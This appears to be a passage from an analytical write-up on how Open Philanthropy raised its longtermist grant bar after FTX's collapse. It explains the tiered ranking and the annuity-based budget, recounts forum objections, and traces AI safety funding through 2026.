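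When Cotra did open a call for proposals, she made it as different from the emergency round as she could. She invited only proposals for benchmarks (standard tests) of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own, and explained in detail what a good benchmark would need. Cotra said the call led to $25 million in grants, and a broader companion call led to another $2–3 million. She was fairly happy with the outcome, but conceded that a sceptic could say she might have funded twice as much work, across ten areas, with far less effort. She still judged renewals, and requests from people Open Philanthropy already knew, largely on the researcher's record and commitment to safety.

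## What did the episode do to Open Philanthropy's own budget and standards?

Open Philanthropy ended the pause with a higher bar for grants but did not plan to spend less. In his January 2023 announcement, Karnofsky estimated that only about 55% of the money it had granted to longtermist work over the previous 18 months would have qualified under the new guidance. He still expected total longtermist funding to hold steady or grow. Some of that money went to the Future Fund's former grantees, but no total for the call has been published, so outsiders cannot separate its cost from other changes in the budget.

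### Three pressures on the bar

Karnofsky gave three reasons for raising the bar, some easier to measure than others: FTX's collapse, Open Philanthropy's shrunken assets and a growing field.

Berger wrote that the available assets of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, "lost almost half their value" over 2022. Much of the loss came from Moskovitz's shares in Meta, Facebook's parent company. Most of it seems to have come before FTX collapsed in November, since Open Philanthropy had already reported a decline of about 40% in the middle of the year. It responded to that decline by cutting its planned 2022 allocation to charities recommended by GiveWell, which evaluates global health charities, from $500 million to $350 million. Open Philanthropy would therefore have faced a tighter budget in 2023 even if FTX had survived. By March 2024 its assets had recovered about half the loss, leaving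 them roughly 25% below their level at the end of 2021.

The only figure for the field's growth is a staff estimate. In 2024, Open Philanthropy thought the set of projects above its funding bar had been growing by around 50% a year for the previous few years, though early evidence suggested that growth might be slowing.

The pressure from FTX's former grantees is the hardest to estimate. The Future Fund had given away $160 million by September 2022 and reportedly left about $90 million unpaid, but neither figure measures how much good work Open Philanthropy was asked to fund. FTX had also affected Open Philanthropy's bar for grants before it failed. Open Philanthropy had helped to pay for Wytham Abbey, an event space in Oxford, while FTX was making huge commitments to the same community. In Open Philanthropy's 2024 review, Berger explained that those commitments had made money look more abundant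 and lowered Open Philanthropy's own bar. After the collapse, the grant would no longer have qualified, and Open Philanthropy asked the Abbey's owner to sell. Berger regretted that the purchase had harmed other people's reputations, but he did not think that falling below a later bar made it a bad grant. He argued that if a funder's expected resources halve and none of its old grants look less attractive, it had been too cautious before.

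### Ranking 18 months of grants

Karnofsky set the new bar in three steps, starting with a rough ranking of nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made over the previous 18 months and some made by funders associated with FTX. Each team's leader ranked that team's grants, using rough estimates of impact and the grantmakers' intuitions, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leaders. The basic test was which of two grants Open Philanthropy would make if it could make only one. He later decided that impact per dollar was a better test, and suspected that most of the rankers had used it anyway because his instructions were vague. Some large grants appeared in the ranking more than once, since the first $1 million given to a project may do much more good than the next.

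Staff then worked out how much Open Philanthropy could afford by estimating the annual spending that would use up its longtermist capital in 20 to 50 years. They assumed longtermist work would eventually receive 30–50% of all the money available to Open Philanthropy, compared with about 30% of what it had allocated up to the end of 2022. Karnofsky considered this conservative because the share might be higher.

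Finally, staff divided the ranking into tiers and calculated what it would cost to fund everything down to each one. They decided to fund all grants in tier 4 or better. Tier 5 grants could go ahead under certain conditions, for example if they took little time to investigate and everyone understood that Open Philanthropy might later stop funding that tier. Karnofsky called the exercise "very messy" and said the choice of cut-off had involved a lot of intuition.

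A grantmaker with a new application would compare it with past grants near the bottom of tier 4. Staff who knew those grants could use this standard, but outsiders could learn little from it. When Benjamin Todd asked in the comments whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as valuable as before, Karnofsky had no good answer. He said Open Philanthropy ranked longtermist grants in large part because it was hard to put numbers on them. Open Philanthropy could be more precise about global health, where it roughly doubled its bar, to about one extra year of healthy life for every $50 spent.

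Ideally, Karnofsky would have estimated the value per dollar of every present and future grant and funded those above the lowest value that Open Philanthropy would ever accept. He had seen several attempts at this but did not trust any of them enough to overrule his informal judgement. He instead started from a sustainable budget. The bar therefore depended on Open Philanthropy's wealth and the other applications as well as a project's merits, so a researcher could fall below it even if the research had not become any worse.

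### Why a higher bar need not mean less spending

About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grantmaking over the 18 months, measured in dollars, fell in tier 4 or better, and about 70% in tier 5 or better. The share that would have received funding under the new guidance was therefore between those two figures, and Karnofsky's 55% is the midpoint.

Suppose Open Philanthropy had granted $100 million over the period. Under the new guidance, $40 million would clearly qualify, $30 million would qualify only under the conditions for tier 5, and staff would refuse the remaining $30 million. If staff approved half of the tier 5 money, grants would total $55 million.

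Suppose more people apply, and requests that meet Open Philanthropy's old standard grow from $100 million to $182 million, with the same mix of quality. Funding 55% of them would cost $100 million, as much as before, even though staff would refuse $82 million of work they once would have supported. Any further growth in the pool would raise spending. If the pool grew 50% a year, it would reach $182 million in about a year and a half.

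The percentages are less informative about an individual applicant's chances. Haydn Belfield, who commented on the post, tried to reconstruct the list from Open Philanthropy's public database and found 142 longtermist grants worth about $235 million. The smallest of the 142 was $2,400, while the ten largest totalled $129 million. One of those ten, $38.9 million for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group, was about 17% of the overall total, so its place in the ranking alone could have changed Karnofsky's percentages substantially. Another commenter, Rubi J. Hudson, asked for separate figures for individuals and organisations, which would have been more useful to someone seeking a small research grant, but Karnofsky had published only the overall percentages.

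Karnofsky also left the FTX-linked grants out of the percentages because he thought figures for Open Philanthropy alone would be easier to interpret. Staff had therefore ranked some of these grants, but the Future Fund's former grantees never learned what share of the ranked grants cleared the new bar.

Karnofsky also expected to discontinue more funding to existing grantees than usual, though he said Open Philanthropy generally tried to give organisations time to plan for it.

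### How long the money should last

The budget in the second step depends on a standard annuity formula. If a fund starts with capital C and earns a real return of r a year (a return after inflation), the constant amount it can spend at the end of each year so that the money runs out after n years is:

C × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

At a 5% return, this comes to 8.0% of the starting capital each year for 20 years, or 5.5% for 50 years. A hypothetical $1 billion fund could spend about $80 million a year for 20 years or $55 million a year for 50. Karnofsky gave the same rounded percentages in a footnote and added that a fund spending slightly under 5% would never run out.

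He described the difference between the two horizons as "not huge". In the example it is about $25 million a year, which many grantees would consider large, but other inputs affect the budget more. Halving the capital halves the annual budget whatever the horizon, and raising the longtermist share from 30% to 50% increases it by two-thirds. Shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 increases it by less than half.

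Karnofsky also said that spending under the new policy could roughly double before it was on pace to use up the capital in about 20 years. Taken literally, this means Open Philanthropy would start by spending about 4% of its longtermist capital a year, less than the assumed return, so the capital would keep growing at first. He wanted room to increase spending because he expected the number of good projects to grow faster than the capital over the next few years.

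Bogdan Ionut Cirstea asked whether this was too slow, given that many people had come to expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what humans can, much sooner. He suggested planning for scenarios in which Open Philanthropy spent at least its AI money within five to ten years. By the same formula, that means spending about 13% of the capital a year over ten years or 23% over five, so the choice of horizon matters much more below 20 years than above it. Robi Rahman agreed, and saw no sense in funding alignment research over 50 years if such AI would arrive in 20.

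Karnofsky replied in March 2023 that even someone who expected transformative AI (AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution) in well under 20 years might want to hold money back. The money could be worth more in a "crunch time" shortly before such AI arrived, when funders would have a clearer idea of what to do. He added that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was some reason to keep a reserve. He accepted that faster spending would make sense if enough good projects lay just below the bar, but after looking down the ranking, he did not think there were enough. This judgment was probably the most important part of his reply, and nobody outside Open Philanthropy could check it without seeing the ranking.

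### Objections to the new standard

Commenters on the November post disagreed over whether to give stranded projects extra money or three-month exit grants, partly because they disagreed about how permanent the shortage would be. One commenter, Denkenberger, pointed out that the loss of FTX justified a higher bar for grants only if the old rate of spending had been right while FTX was there. Anyone who expected effective altruism to attract more billionaires could justify spending at the 2022 rate or even faster. Jakob, who had asked for the extra money, agreed that a funder who can predict a lower bar in future should lower it now, though he still accepted some rise.

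Denkenberger's argument looks better in hindsight. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Berger wrote that the AI boom seemed poised to bring a surge of new philanthropy and that Good Ventures wanted to give faster. Open Philanthropy might have been able to afford the grants it refused in 2023. But it could not have counted on that in November 2022, when its assets were down by almost half and the field's other large funder was bankrupt.

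Will Aldred proposed making up the shortfall by moving money from global health to longtermist work. Readers were almost evenly divided, with a net agreement score of −1 after 50 votes. Jonathan Paulson asked whether Open Philanthropy had moved money from longtermist work to global health when FTX arrived. Tyler Johnston looked at its grants database and found no sign that it had.

Open Philanthropy eventually moved in the direction Aldred wanted. After an internal review that began at the end of 2022, it decided to keep the higher bar and aim to roughly double its spending on global catastrophic risks, its new name for the longtermist portfolio, over the next few years. The increase depended on finding enough sufficiently cost-effective projects. It also reduced its support for GiveWell's recommended charities to $100 million a year. If the supply of good catastrophic-risk projects stopped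 growing, Open Philanthropy would have to lower the bar or move the money elsewhere, and it had not decided which.

The January announcement started a separate argument about secrecy. The commenter weeatquince asked Open Philanthropy to publish the full tiered list, noting that global health funders were already open about which charities they considered above and below their bar. weeatquince argued that publishing the list would let people starting new organisations judge what Open Philanthropy would support, other donors fill the gaps, and critics challenge the reasoning. The commenter also said that uncertainty about future funding already made some people hesitate to found longtermist projects.

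Aleks_K replied that readers would take a tier as a verdict on an organisation, when staff had judged only one grant, and would compare grants without most of the information behind the rankings. Another commenter, Jason, doubted that the tiers were precise enough to publish, because staff had produced them quickly to find a cut-off and had little reason to separate tier 1 carefully from tier 2. He suggested treating each placement as accurate to within one tier either way.

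As a compromise, Jonas Vollmer suggested letting grantees choose to have their tiers made public, and he volunteered his own programme, the Atlas Fellowship. Staff at three effective altruism organisations, Rethink Priorities, Lightcone and QURI, quickly volunteered theirs. Belfield warned that contacting 100 or more grantees would take senior staff a lot of time, especially if some disputed their placement. David Manheim thought that half a dozen examples would provide most of the benefit. But if only confident organisations volunteered, readers would learn little from the examples about where the bar lay, and one commenter joked that he would take part only if his tier was "pretty good". Vollmer withdrew his proposal a few days later because he no longer trusted readers to interpret the tiers correctly.

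Several people preferred that Open Philanthropy tell grantees their tiers privately. This would have avoided most of the problems with a public list and helped organisations judge whether to expect a renewal. Karnofsky answered other questions in the thread in March but did not respond to either proposal.

### Spending after the pause

Open Philanthropy's total giving kept rising through the episode. It recommended roughly $400 million in 2021, over $650 million in 2022, and over $750 million in 2023, for which Berger had expected over $700 million. These totals include global health, so they could rise without any growth in longtermist funding. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its grants for catastrophic risks had not "increased much yet" in 2023, when it expanded its staff more than its giving. Karnofsky's forecast of flat or rising funding was only narrowly correct.

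Technical AI safety followed a similar course at first and then grew quickly.

| Year | All grants | Technical AI safety | AI safety, security and fieldbuilding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | over $650M | about $25M | – |
| 2023 | over $750M | about $25M by mid-October | – |
| 2024 | – | $46M | $168M |
| 2025 | over $1 billion | $157M | $351M |
| 2026 | – | – | on track for over $1 billion |

Cotra gave the technical AI safety figures for 2022 and 2023 in *New roles on my team*. She described the 2023 figure only as "a similar amount" to the 2022 one, with more than two months of the year left, and no full-year total seems to be public. Both figures were considerably larger than the annual totals for the several years before 2022. The emergency grants may have contributed to that rise, but no published breakdown shows by how much, and some of them may have replaced other grants that Open Philanthropy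 would have made.

Published figures for 2024 range from $40 million to roughly $50 million. The lower figure comes from a recruitment notice issued in late 2025, in which Open Philanthropy also said it was on track for over $130 million that year. The higher figure comes from *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025). The table uses the results from Coefficient Giving's later letter, which were $46 million for 2024 and $157 million for 2025.

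The last column covers a wider set of grants and comes from Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, written in 2026. Technical AI safety was about 27% of that category in 2024 and 45% in 2025. Because the share is changing so quickly, the 2026 figure can't be used to work out how much of the billion dollars is for technical research.

Money does not seem to have been the main limit on technical AI safety grants between 2022 and 2024. Cotra thought in October 2023 that her programme could readily at least double its spending if she had more staff. Peter Favaloro, who later took over the programme, also blamed a shortage of grantmakers. He added that Open Philanthropy had looked for opportunities it was missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to fund.

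Berger concluded in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had expanded its technical AI safety funding too slowly and was "now playing catchup". He attributed this to difficulty hiring qualified senior people and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. Open Philanthropy had been slow to see that advances in AI were making technical research more useful. This partly supports Cirstea's complaint about the pace, although Berger did not blame the 20-to-50-year plan or the higher bar. But a low opinion of a field can, like a high bar, lead grantmakers to reject projects they would later have wanted to fund.

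The growth in 2025 followed a new call for technical proposals, a larger team under Favaloro and a quicker approval process. Coefficient Giving said that more capable AI models had made it easier to test safety ideas by experiment, so researchers now lacked money and talent more than promising directions. For 2026, it cited the need to prepare organisations for new donors and the possibility that transformative AI would arrive within a few years.

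None of these explanations mentions the emergency programme. Open Philanthropy did say that the 2022 call had led it to strong opportunities across its catastrophic-risk work. Some of those grantees may have received more money later, but Open Philanthropy did not name them or give a total. The later expansion also involved much larger sums. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, more than twice what the Future Fund was known to have given to all its causes by September 2022.
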